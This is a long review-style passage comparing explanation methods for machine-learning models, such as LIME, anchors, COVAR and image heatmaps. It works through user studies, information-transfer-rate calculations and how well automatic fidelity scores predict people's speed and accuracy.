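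Anchors had higher automatic precision than LIME, and students were also faster with them, so ranking the two methods by precision gives the same order as ranking them by time. Ranking by coverage mostly gives the opposite order, since tuned LIME had wider coverage than anchors for five of the six models on the income and rearrest data. Anchors had wider coverage on the loan data, but the user study did not include that data.

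The conflict is easier to see with 1,000 held-out people from the income data and the boosted-tree model. An average anchor applies to about 97 of them and matches the model on about 93. Naive LIME makes a prediction for all 1,000 and matches the model on 810, with 190 errors. Anchors are the better method if an error is costly and the reader can leave a case undecided. Naive LIME is better if the reader has to predict every case. (A developer can narrow the gap by showing several well-chosen anchors. On the rearrest data, ten of them covered about half of the instances in simulation.)

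The students' results show the same trade-off. LIME users correctly predicted a larger share of all instances in every comparison, but they made more confident mistakes in most comparisons. With a single anchor, students correctly predicted about as many income instances as they had with no explanation, and fewer than half as many rearrest instances. The anchor improved their accuracy mainly because they became more selective about which instances to predict.

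The automatic scores only roughly matched the students' results. On the rearrest data, simulated naive readers had a precision of 66% to 77% with LIME, while students with one LIME explanation reached 98%. Unlike the simulated readers, the students could decline to answer, and they did so for almost half of the instances. The share of instances the students predicted also differs from an anchor's coverage. The average anchor on the income data applied to about a tenth of instances, but students who had seen one anchor predicted 43%. They may have seen unusually broad anchors or used what they learned from the ten earlier examples.

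### Tasks that require an answer to every question

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed the "I don't know" option, partly so that their results would not favour "overly niche explanations". They tested 32 trained undergraduates. In the forward simulation task, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for new instances. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new instances again. They could not look back at the explanations while predicting. In a second task, students predicted how the output would change, if at all, when the researchers altered an instance.

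On census income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points across the two tasks, from a baseline of about 71%. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Anchors had the higher precision in the earlier study with one explanation, but one would expect this reversal when narrow rules no longer benefit from abstentions. However, each estimate has a margin of error of almost 9 points, so the experiment does not establish that LIME is better than anchors. On film reviews, neither method clearly improved accuracy. Hase and Bansal let students read at their own pace and did not report reading times, so their study cannot show whether LIME's larger gain took more time.

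An automatic score can reproduce this order if it also requires an answer every time. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human participant with a trained program. After 16 training examples, the program predicted the model's output with 94% accuracy using LIME, 89% using anchors and 82% without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants scored 82%, 76% and 71% in the same conditions. The program's scores gave the same ranking but overestimated how well people would do, and they do not measure how long a person would take.

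The wording of the questions can favour one format even more directly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman et al., 2025) tested six ways of displaying explanations of loan decisions on 438 online participants, scoring comprehension rather than speed or fidelity. LIME had the highest average score, 41.2, and anchors the lowest, 23.0. Participants had to predict the model's decision, identify the most influential feature, and identify the features that pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". LIME displays the answers to the last two questions, while readers of an anchor had to infer those answers from a set of conditions that is enough for the output.

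### A text study with higher fidelity for weights

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, concluded that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. They trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative and measured how often simpler models gave the same label. A logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, matched the classifier on at least 99% of reviews. A decision tree, which they treated as a set of rules, matched it on 76% to 88%, depending on how many words the models could use.

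This result doesn't contradict the precision figures for anchors, because Cesarini and colleagues computed fidelity only for global explanations, which describe the whole model. LIME and anchors are local methods, which explain one prediction at a time. The study scored LIME by the correlation between its weights and the effect of changing words, and scored anchors by the correctness of their rules, so the two scores are not on the same scale. With 10,000 words available, the average anchor applied to only 7% of reviews, so an anchor would also do badly on agreement across all reviews unless the evaluator added a default prediction.

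The choice of classifier also favoured feature weights. Cesarini and colleagues explained a linear classifier, which adds up word weights, so another linear formula would probably match it closely. The *Anchors* simulation included boosted trees and neural networks, whose behaviour a single set of weights may describe poorly.

Cesarini and colleagues recruited 42 people online and timed them as they labeled reviews as positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. They reported the times as plots. Logistic-regression weights generally lengthened response times. LIME's effect was mixed, though the slower answers became faster. The decision tree's rules shortened response times. Anchors did too, and for this reason Cesarini and colleagues judged them the most useful of the four.

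Participants, however, were more satisfied with the global explanations, logistic regression and the decision tree. These averaged 3.04 and 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.62 for anchors and 2.55 for LIME. When 39 participants chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 picked logistic regression and only one picked anchors. Cesarini and colleagues attribute this preference to the global explanations containing words that seemed more relevant to films.

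The study has both a fidelity score and response times for logistic regression and the decision tree. The weights matched the classifier more closely, but people answered faster with the rules. This conflict is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants were judging the review rather than predicting the classifier's output, and could answer without understanding the classifier. The paper does not report how many of their answers were correct, so some of the faster answers may have come from people following the hint without checking it, and the classifier mislabelled about one review in seven.

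Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, did check people's answers against the true outcomes in a similar task. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve loans, and different groups saw different forms of help, including SHAP weights and anchors. SHAP weights did not make decisions more accurate than the other forms. Cau and Spano measured effort by asking people how difficult each task was, so their results don't show which format was faster.

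## Highlighted words in text, scored in bits per second

Cesarini and colleagues timed people labelling film reviews but did not report how many labels were correct. Schmidt and Biessmann, two Amazon researchers, had already recorded both speed and accuracy on a similar task in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and combined them into one number, in bits per second. They wanted a common score for explanation methods, based on how quickly and how well people work with the explanations.

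### Choosing three words

Schmidt and Biessmann recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two labelling tasks. In one, workers read a book's product description and picked one of nine categories. In the other, they read a film review of 400 to 1,000 characters and decided whether it was positive or negative. Nine different workers labelled each of the 6,130 descriptions and 1,024 reviews.

For each label, the researchers randomly chose one of three displays: plain text, text with three words highlighted in yellow by LIME, or text with three words highlighted by a method they call COVAR. Clicking a start button revealed the text and started the timer. Workers never saw the model's prediction, so the highlighted words were their only information about it. The instructions asked for the correct label rather than the model's output, so the task was not quite forward simulation.

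The model was a logistic regression with a weight for each word and category. LIME chose its three words using 2,500 copies of each text with random words removed.

COVAR, short for covariance, uses the whole collection of texts:

1. Run the model on held-out texts and record its output for each category.
2. For each word and category, calculate how strongly the word's presence goes together with a high output. If X is the table of texts and words, and ŷ is the list of outputs for one category, the scores are Xᵀŷ.
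3. For the text in question, take the category that the model considers most likely, multiply each word's value in the text by its score for that category, and highlight the top three words.

The obvious alternative, highlighting the words with the largest weights in the model, can mislead when words tend to occur together. Suppose "waste" and "time" nearly always appear in the same reviews. The model might put most of the weight on "waste" and little on "time", although both are typical of the reviews it classifies as negative. COVAR would give both words high scores.

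COVAR is also cheap to run. It took 0.014 seconds per text on a laptop, against 0.75 seconds for LIME.

### Faster and more accurate labels

| Task | Highlights | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | None | 61.7 | 8.67 |
| Books | LIME | 64.5 | 8.10 |
| Books | COVAR | 65.9 | 8.12 |
| Film reviews | None | 78.0 | 8.91 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 81.7 | 7.18 |
| Film reviews | COVAR | 84.5 | 6.66 |

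Workers were faster and more accurate with highlights in both tasks. The differences were statistically significant, but the tests seem to have compared all three displays together, so they do not establish that COVAR beats LIME.

The averages for books have some exceptions. In one category, COVAR raised accuracy from 65% to 69% but slowed workers by more than a second. In another, LIME lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%, even though Schmidt and Biessmann say the improvement held in all cases.

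In a separate experiment on the books, the researchers highlighted random words to test whether highlighting helps simply by making people concentrate. Workers' combined score for speed and accuracy was 4.5% lower than with plain text, so the choice of words matters. The study did not test useful words chosen without the model, such as words from a list of common terms of praise and complaint. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from pointing workers to informative words, which doesn't require them to understand anything about the model.

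### The information transfer rate

Schmidt and Biessmann start from the idea that an explanation is intuitive if people make fast and accurate decisions with it. Their score is the information transfer rate, which is the mutual information between people's answers and the model's outputs, divided by the mean answer time:

rate = I(A; M) / t

Here A stands for the answers, M for the model's outputs and t for the mean time in seconds. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

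I(A; M) = Σ p(a, m) log₂ [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of an answer a and an output m. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Someone who labels every review "positive" provides zero bits, despite being right about half the time. The "allow everyone" rule in the loan example gets an F1 of zero for much the same reason.

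One can also replace the model's outputs with the true labels, Y, to measure how much correct information workers produce per second. Schmidt and Biessmann report both versions. The one with true labels is easier to check because they also published workers' accuracy.

For a task with two equally common classes, the formula becomes much simpler. Before seeing a worker's answer, we have one full bit of uncertainty about the label. Suppose that workers have the same accuracy a on positive and negative reviews. Then any answer they give is right with probability a, and the uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy of a:

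h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

The answer has therefore supplied 1 − h(a) bits, and

rate = (1 − h(a)) / t

With COVAR, accuracy on film reviews was 0.845. Since h(0.845) is about 0.622, each answer supplied 1 − 0.622 = 0.378 bits. Dividing by 6.66 seconds gives 0.057 bits per second.

| Highlights | Accuracy (%) | Bits per review | Seconds | Calculated bits per second | Published bits per second |
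|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 0.240 | 8.91 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| LIME | 81.7 | 0.314 | 7.18 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| COVAR | 84.5 | 0.378 | 6.66 | 0.057 | 0.060 |

The published rates are slightly higher because workers were not equally accurate on both classes. With COVAR, they labelled 92.4% of positive reviews correctly but only 76.8% of negative ones. A "negative" answer was therefore right about 91% of the time, and a "positive" answer only 80% of the time. This difference in reliability provides extra information that the simplified formula ignores. Using the separate accuracies gives 0.060 for COVAR, as published. The same calculation gives 0.028 for plain text and 0.046 for LIME, with their accuracies on negative reviews worked out from the averages.

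### How much of the gain came from speed

The rate with COVAR was a little over twice the rate with plain text, which is the basis for Schmidt and Biessmann's claim that explanations can more than double productivity. In the calculated figures, the gain has two factors. Bits per review rose from 0.240 to 0.378, a factor of 1.58. Time per review fell from 8.91 to 6.66 seconds, which lets workers get through 1.34 times as many reviews in the same time. Multiplying the two gives 2.11.

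Accuracy therefore contributed more than speed. With COVAR, workers' greater accuracy alone would have raised the rate from 0.027 to 0.042 bits per second, and their greater speed alone would have raised it to 0.036. With LIME, the two effects were closer, with accuracy multiplying the rate by 1.31 and speed by 1.24.

An accuracy gain of 6.5 percentage points provides 58% more information because the scale isn't linear. In a two-class task, answers at the 50% starting point provide no information, and each extra percentage point adds more than the last.

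| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per answer | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1 |

"Doubled productivity" thus refers to bits. The gain in correct labels was smaller. Workers with plain text produced 5.3 correct labels a minute, and workers with COVAR produced 7.6, an increase of 45%.

In both tasks, COVAR ranked first, LIME second and plain text last, whether scored by accuracy alone or by information transfer rate, which also accounts for time. In the book task, LIME and COVAR took practically the same time, so COVAR's lead over LIME there comes from accuracy.

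### When workers follow a wrong model

On film reviews, the rate measured against the model's outputs rose from 0.020 to 0.072 bits per second, an increase of 260%, compared with 113% when measured against the true labels. This gap is a bad sign, because it means COVAR brought workers' answers closer to the model's outputs than to the true labels.

Schmidt and Biessmann defined a trust coefficient as the information rate measured against the model's outputs divided by the rate measured against the true labels. A value above 1 means people's answers carry more information about what the model predicted than about what was correct.

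| Task | Highlights | Rate against model's outputs | Rate against true labels | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | None | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.946 |
| Books | LIME | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.956 |
| Books | COVAR | 0.189 | 0.197 | 0.959 |
| Film reviews | None | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.713 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.961 |
| Film reviews | COVAR | 0.072 | 0.060 | 1.215 |

Only COVAR on film reviews went above 1, and Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that workers there trusted the model too much. The workers didn't see the model's predictions, but they could infer them from the highlighted words. For example, a review might list everything the critics hated about a film and then disagree with them. If the model labels it negative, COVAR will tend to highlight the complaints, and a worker who skims the review may well answer "negative".

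For a two-class task, the coefficient has a simple interpretation. When the model is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. When it is wrong, a worker either repeats its error or gives the correct answer. Let e be the share of reviews that the model gets wrong and q the share of those errors that workers repeat. Then

agreement with the model − accuracy = e (2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is more than half. So, leaving aside differences between the classes, a trust coefficient above 1 means workers repeated most of the model's errors.

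Schmidt and Biessmann don't report q, but their rates allow a rough estimate. If we convert each rate back into a percentage with the simplified formula and assume that the model was wrong on 13% of the reviews, as it was on the full test set, workers repeated about a third of the model's errors with plain text, about half with LIME and about 60% with COVAR.

COVAR still raised accuracy overall because the model was right more often than the workers. On these rough figures, COVAR would lower workers' accuracy if the model were right less than about 70% of the time, assuming workers followed it just as readily.

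The coefficient does have a flaw. Schmidt and Biessmann write that it also captures how long people spend on a decision, so that sceptical people who slow down when the model is wrong would lower it. But both rates have the same mean time in the denominator, and it cancels:

[I(A; M) / t] / [I(A; Y) / t] = I(A; M) / I(A; Y)

The coefficient would be the same if every worker had taken ten times as long. One would have to time the answers on the model's errors separately to detect the kind of scepticism they describe.

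Schmidt and Biessmann's trust coefficient for random highlights is also puzzling. It is 0.673, far below the 0.946 for plain text. If one of the two rates fell by only 4.5%, the other must have changed by about a third. The random highlights came from a separate experiment, so a different baseline may explain the value.

### Fast agreement as a warning

The information transfer rate goes up when people quickly agree with a wrong model, an objection that the trust coefficient partly answers. The increase is correct if the aim is to measure how well people can predict the model, since a faithful explanation should let them predict its mistakes too. But the workers were trying to label reviews correctly, and each mistake they repeated from the model was a failure at that task that still raised the score.

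Biessmann's later paper with Refiano, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), describes quickly following a wrong prediction as "a clear sign of unhealthy algorithmic bias", where "algorithmic bias" means too much trust in a model. They therefore counted how often people gave the model's answer when the model was wrong. This count is easier to interpret than a ratio of two rates, and the estimate of q above is meant to recover it.

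Schmidt and Biessmann used film reviews and COVAR again in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, selecting 50 reviews so that the model was right on exactly 80% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones. Before labelling the reviews, participants chose between safe payments and lotteries, which measured their attitude to risk. How much they over-relied on the model depended significantly on this attitude. A single rate for an explanation method averages over these differences, so it may not carry over to users with a different attitude to risk, such as doctors or judges.

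In a summary of related work in *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner report that people made up to six times more mistakes by following incorrect predictions than by ignoring correct ones. If that is typical, the main danger of an easily understood explanation is that people accept it when they shouldn't.

These replies settle the objection only if researchers report the extra numbers. Someone who saw only the 0.072 bits per second for COVAR could not tell that some of it came from shared mistakes. Researchers should report that figure alongside the rate against the true labels and the share of model errors that people repeat.

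### Quick mistakes and slow answers

The rate also sets a trade-off between speed and accuracy that many users would reject. Suppose people using one explanation are 80% accurate and take 6 seconds, while people using another are 95% accurate and take 20 seconds. The first explanation scores 0.278 bits / 6 seconds = 0.046 bits per second, and the second scores 0.714 / 20 = 0.036. The first ranks higher even though people using it make four times as many mistakes.

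For 1,000 cases, the first explanation takes an hour and 40 minutes and produces 200 errors, while the second takes just over five and a half hours and produces 50. The quick explanation could be the sensible choice for sorting film reviews, but it almost certainly isn't for diagnoses. Other ways of combining speed and accuracy let the evaluator choose how heavily to weight errors.

Bits per second can favour quick answers over more accurate ones, and repeating the quick answers may not make up the difference. If three workers each take 6 seconds and are right 80% of the time, their majority answer takes 18 seconds of work and is right about 90% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. One worker who is 95% accurate in 20 seconds still does better. In practice the three workers' mistakes would not be independent, because they would all see the same highlights. Bits per second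 is a natural unit for a communication line, where engineers can encode a message so that errors get corrected at the other end, but a labelling task has no such encoding.

Mutual information also does not reflect the direction of the relationship. People who chose the wrong label 80% of the time would score as highly as people who chose the right one 80% of the time, because one could reverse their answers. This is unlikely to matter for film reviews, but it could matter if people systematically misread an explanation, for example by taking a chart's colour for "pushes towards approval" to mean the opposite. Publishing accuracy next to the rate, as Schmidt and Biessmann do, solves the problem.

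### What the timer included

The measured time covers the whole task, including reading the review. A review of 400 to 1,000 characters has roughly 70 to 180 words, and most adults read about four words a second, so a full reading would take about 18 to 45 seconds. With plain text, workers answered in about 9 seconds on average, so they must have been skimming. When words were highlighted, workers probably used the highlights to decide where to look.

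The experiment measures only the net effect of the highlights, which presumably took some time to look at but saved more by letting people skip text. The time needed to read COVAR's three yellow words therefore can't be isolated from its 6.66 seconds, even by subtracting the time for plain text, which gives −2.25 seconds. The net effect is enough for deciding whether to add highlights to a labelling tool. It is less useful for judging the effort of understanding an explanation when the user has to read the whole text anyway, as a lawyer reviewing a contract might.

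Schmidt and Biessmann also hope that a rate in bits per second will make results easier to compare across tasks, but their own results show that the rate depends partly on the task. With plain text, workers took about the same time on books as on film reviews and were less accurate, at 62% against 78%, yet their rate on books was six times as high, at 0.165 against 0.028. A correct choice among the nine book categories supplies up to about 3.2 bits, while a correct choice between the two review categories supplies at most one. Longer texts would also lower the rate, regardless of the explanation. Comparisons are therefore safest between methods tested on the same texts, with the same model and the same instructions. Schmidt and Biessmann kept the texts and the model fixed within each task for this reason.

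### No fidelity score for the highlights

The study's F1 scores measure how well the logistic regression predicted the true labels of held-out texts, with averages of 0.86 for books and 0.87 for film reviews. Schmidt and Biessmann did not calculate how faithfully LIME's or COVAR's three words represented the model. They ranked the two methods by human performance, so the study has no fidelity ranking that this result could reverse.

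However, a deletion score might rank LIME above COVAR, even though workers did better with COVAR. LIME chooses words by removing them and observing how the model's output changes, which is close to what a deletion score measures. COVAR can choose a word, such as "time" in the earlier example, because it usually appears alongside more heavily weighted words, and removing such a word would hardly change the output. Testing this would only have required running the model again on each text without the three words.

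### Highlighting words or whole sentences

Schmidt and Biessmann later worked with other researchers on *More Than Words* (Zafar et al., 2021), which used the rate to compare highlighted words with highlighted sentences. The team suspected that scattered words are hard to interpret because they lack context. Their model was BERT, a neural network for text that takes account of word order. They used SHAP to find the most influential words or sentences and highlighted 10% of the text in either case, cutting a sentence short if it went over the limit.

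Workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka each labelled 50 texts, shown as plain text, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. One task again used film reviews, and the other asked whether a Wikipedia article's tone was promotional or neutral. Zafar and colleagues calculated the rate against the true labels, partly because the model was right so often (92% of film reviews and 94% of articles in testing) that predicting its answer and finding the correct one were nearly the same task. The times below are the published totals divided by 50.

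| Task | Highlights | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per text | Published bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 87 | 42 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews | Words | 80 | 42 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | Sentences | 84 | 42 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia | None | 62 | 46 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia | Words | 61 | 63 | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences | 65 | 41 | 0.0018 |

(The software function that they used for mutual information works with natural logarithms, so the rates are probably not in bits unless they converted them. This affects every row equally and leaves the order unchanged.)

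Highlighting sentences gave a higher bit rate than highlighting words in both tasks. On the Wikipedia articles, accuracy again contributed more than speed to the difference. Accuracy was only four points higher with sentences, but by the simplified formula a rise from 61% to 65% multiplies the information per answer by about 1.9, because answers at 61% supply so little. People also took about a third less time with sentences, so they could label about 1.5 times as many texts in the same period.

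These rates come from only 12 to 15 people per condition, and on the Wikipedia task the variation between people was about as large as the average rate. Zafar and colleagues describe sentences as significantly better than words, but the difference in accuracy was not significant in either task after correction for multiple comparisons.

The film results also depend on how one averages the rate. Plain text and highlighted sentences tie at 0.009, even though people took the same time with both and were less accurate with highlighted sentences. Using average accuracy and time in the simplified formula would give highlighted sentences a rate about 17% lower. Zafar and colleagues instead averaged each person's rate, which gives more weight to people who were both quick and accurate. Times varied most with highlighted sentences, so a few such people may have produced the tie.

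In the 2019 study, three highlighted words raised accuracy on film reviews and saved about two seconds. In this one, highlighting 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 87% to 80% and saved no time. The studies differ in the model, the explanation method, the website and the number of highlighted words, so it isn't possible to say which difference was responsible. One likely factor is that the Toloka workers spent about 42 seconds on each review, compared with 9 in the 2019 study. People who read the whole review gain less from being shown where to look, and more than 20 highlighted words scattered across an average-length review could distract them.

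Unlike the 2019 study, this one has an automatic score for the explanations. Zafar and colleagues removed words or sentences in order of importance until the model changed its answer, and recorded how much of the text they had to remove, where less is better. They call this infidelity, but they calculate it differently from Shanklin and colleagues' infidelity score.

With BERT on film reviews, 15% of the text had to be removed word by word, or 61% sentence by sentence. On the Wikipedia articles, it was 38% and 57%. The automatic score is therefore better for words in both tasks, but people had higher bit rates with sentences.

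The fidelity score does not compare the two formats fairly, even though this result looks like a reversal of its ranking. Removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words, which count towards the total. Another reason, Zafar and colleagues suggest, is that the important words are spread throughout a review, so nearly every sentence may have to be removed before the model changes its answer. But one clear sentence can be enough for a reader to tell whether a review is positive. The score also depends on the full ranking of words or sentences, while people saw only the top 10% of the text.

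Sentences did better than words in other automatic tests in the same study. Zafar and colleagues trained two BERT models on film reviews from different random starting points. The models made nearly identical predictions, and the researchers compared their explanations. The top quarter of sentences was identical for the two models in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of words never was. This test measures the stability of an explanation instead of its fidelity. On the Wikipedia articles, however, words were more stable than sentences.

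## Heatmaps whose automatic scores do not predict what people can do

Zafar and colleagues' automatic score was not a very fair way to compare highlighted words with highlighted sentences. Heatmaps for images allow a fairer comparison, because every method gives a number to each pixel of the same picture. Two studies ranked heatmap methods by automatic scores and by how well people did with them, and found little relation between the two rankings. A later experiment directly controlled the fidelity of its heatmaps, and its results suggest why the relation is hard to detect.

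### Recognising partly hidden faces

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed the same partly hidden photographs of faces to people and to a neural network that recognises emotions. Both had to decide whether each face was angry or happy. Three methods of feature attribution determined which pixels to show:

- The gradient measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly.
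- Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the units in each layer until every pixel has a share.
- Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but discards negative values as it works back through the network.

Each photograph appeared ten times per method, starting with the top-ranked 5% of its pixels and ending with 60%. The 62 participants were workers on Mechanical Turk. Each judged ten photographs with all three methods, 300 images in total, and could answer "I don't know".

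Participants named an emotion in only 663 of 1,860 answers when 6% of the pixels were visible, and everyone answered correctly when 60% were visible. Between those levels, they were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation and then the gradient. The methods differed most when about 15% of the pixels were visible.

The automatic score was the network's own accuracy on the same masked photographs. It did not rank the explanation methods consistently, and at some mask sizes the gradient came first, although people did worst with it. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people do not represent what is useful to people.

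That conclusion may be right, but this network was poorly suited to testing it. In their longer 2019 paper, Biessmann and Refiano report that it had an average recall of 0.59 on 114 unmasked photographs, meaning it labelled about 59% of them correctly. Since 69 of the 114 faces were happy, answering "happy" every time would have scored 61%. The network also made only one prediction for each photograph, method and mask size, while the human figures average over 62 people. One would expect so few predictions by such a weak network to produce an unstable order.

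The score isn't strictly a measure of fidelity either, because it compares the network's answers with the true emotion. If the network mistakes an angry face for a happy one, a faithful heatmap should show the pixels behind that mistake, but the result would count as a failure on this score. The participants were also judging the face, not the network. A method that tended to pick out eyes and mouths would have helped them whether or not the network relied on those features.

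Guided backpropagation also had a drawback. When 6% to 19% of the pixels were visible, participants tended to repeat the network's wrong answers more often with it than with the other methods. This may be partly because they chose "I don't know" less often, and so had more chances to give wrong answers of any kind.

Biessmann and Refiano recorded reaction times, and the abstract of their 2021 paper mentions task time, but the paper reports no times. The 2019 version plots them and discusses them in one paragraph. People answered quickly when almost everything was hidden, slightly more slowly at around 15% visible, and quickly again once they had recognised the emotion and kept clicking the same label. That version gives no average time for any of the three methods and does not test whether they differed. The published ranking is therefore based only on accuracy and does not show whether guided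 backpropagation also made people faster.

Better reporting would only partly solve this problem. Participants saw each photograph again with more of it visible, so many of the recorded times measure how quickly someone repeated an earlier answer.

### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used forward simulation, which tests whether people understand the model and not just the picture. They collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed their checks. The participants took part in one of three tasks:

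- **Huskies and wolves.** The researchers had biased the model so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The model distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to notice details such as the veins and edges.
- **Foxes.** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

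In the husky and fox tasks, the researchers chose pictures so that the model was wrong half the time. Anyone who named the right animal every time would match the model's answer on only 50% of them.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the test because a heatmap can give away the answer without helping anyone understand the model. Participants could look back at the five pictures they had studied, so the test did not depend on memory.

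About 30 people per task saw heatmaps from each method. Another group, the no-explanation control, saw only the pictures and outputs. The researchers' score, Utility, compares the two:

Utility = human agreement after training with heatmaps / human agreement after training without them

They combined the results of the three rounds into one figure, called Utility, where a value of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. In the husky task, for example, human agreement averaged 82.5% with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM and 61.6% without heatmaps, which gives a Utility of 1.34.

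Four of the six methods calculate a gradient for each pixel. Saliency is the plain gradient, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the picture, and the other two combine it with the pixel values in different ways. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but for one of the network's last layers. That layer divides the picture into a coarse grid, so Grad-CAM's heatmaps look like soft blobs. The seconds in the table are the average total time per participant.

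| Method | Huskies: Utility | Seconds | Leaves: Utility | Seconds | Foxes: Utility | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 208 | 1.13 | 213 | 1.00 | 202 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 210 | 1.05 | 238 | 0.95 | 208 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 213 | 1.11 | 217 | 0.98 | 219 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 216 | 1.13 | 269 | 0.93 | 244 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 221 | 1.10 | 229 | 0.92 | 274 |
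| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 169 | 1.10 | 155 | 0.90 | 269 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no heatmap for huskies, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for leaves. No method helped with foxes.

Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with the deletion score. They describe the relation as weak and possibly negative, since the least useful methods in the husky and leaf tasks were among the most faithful by this score. Two other fidelity scores predicted Utility no better. They plot the relation but give no correlation coefficients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the plot as showing a negative correlation for huskies and leaves but no general relation across the three tasks.

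The negative correlation is easy to overstate because each task has only six methods. With so few points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that one can't pick the most useful heatmap by its deletion score, but much weaker evidence that faithful heatmaps are worse for people.

### Where to look and what to look for

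Other properties of the heatmaps may explain more of the differences in usefulness. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps suit a model that relies on something large, such as a snowy background, and fine ones suit a model that relies on small details, such as leaf veins. Saliency, which marks scattered pixels, came joint last for huskies and joint first for leaves. They also estimated each heatmap's complexity by how much an image-compression program could shrink it. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

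For the foxes, the researchers favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch on a fox's ear does not show whether the model responded to the ear's shape, colour or size. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted patches from the two classes looked. Similarity was high for foxes with every method, and methods with more similar patches tended to have lower Utility.

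This seems plausible, but high similarity can't be the whole reason for the failure. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41 for leaves and 0.39 for foxes, yet it helped people with leaves but not with foxes.

### Time spent with the heatmaps

The image-classifier study is one of the few with both fidelity scores and times for the same explanations. The researchers tested for a link between total time and Utility and found none. In the husky task, Grad-CAM was the most useful method and the fastest. Among the other five methods, time rose with Utility, but only from 208 to 221 seconds, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence with about 30 people per method.

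People who had trained with Saliency matched the model on 84.8% of the test pictures of leaves and finished in 213 seconds on average. Those who had trained with Grad-CAM matched it on 82.6% and finished in 155 seconds. Someone who cared about speed might well prefer Grad-CAM, even though its score was about two percentage points lower.

These totals are limited as measures of interpretation time because they combine the time people spent studying heatmaps with the time they spent answering, when they saw the new picture without a heatmap. The researchers also published no times for the no-explanation control, so it isn't clear whether heatmaps saved or added time.

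### Heatmaps with a known fidelity

Heatmap methods differ in sharpness and complexity as well as fidelity, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied fidelity but kept the heatmaps' appearance the same. They used line graphs instead of photographs so that participants could not use their knowledge of animals or faces.

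They built each graph in four steps:

1. Generate a line of 200 points that wanders up and down at random.
2. Add a peak for class A or a valley for class B. It is 30 points wide and can be anywhere on the line.
3. Colour the region of the peak or valley as a heatmap would, with some noise to make it look realistic.
4. For a less faithful heatmap, slide the coloured region sideways, so that it overlaps the true region by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

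The researchers used a fixed rule in place of a real model. The rule always answered A for a peak and B for a valley, so they knew the true explanation and could set fidelity (which they call correctness) exactly. The heatmap showed only where to look, so it did not reveal the answer. The random line also had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily find the right one without help.

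The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of one fidelity level. They predicted the AI's output for 20 training graphs, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test graphs without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used. The main measure, forward simulation accuracy, is the same as human agreement on the test graphs, and guessing would give 0.5.

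| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

For each comparison between levels, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell at all and whether they could rule out a fall of .10 or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 graphs.

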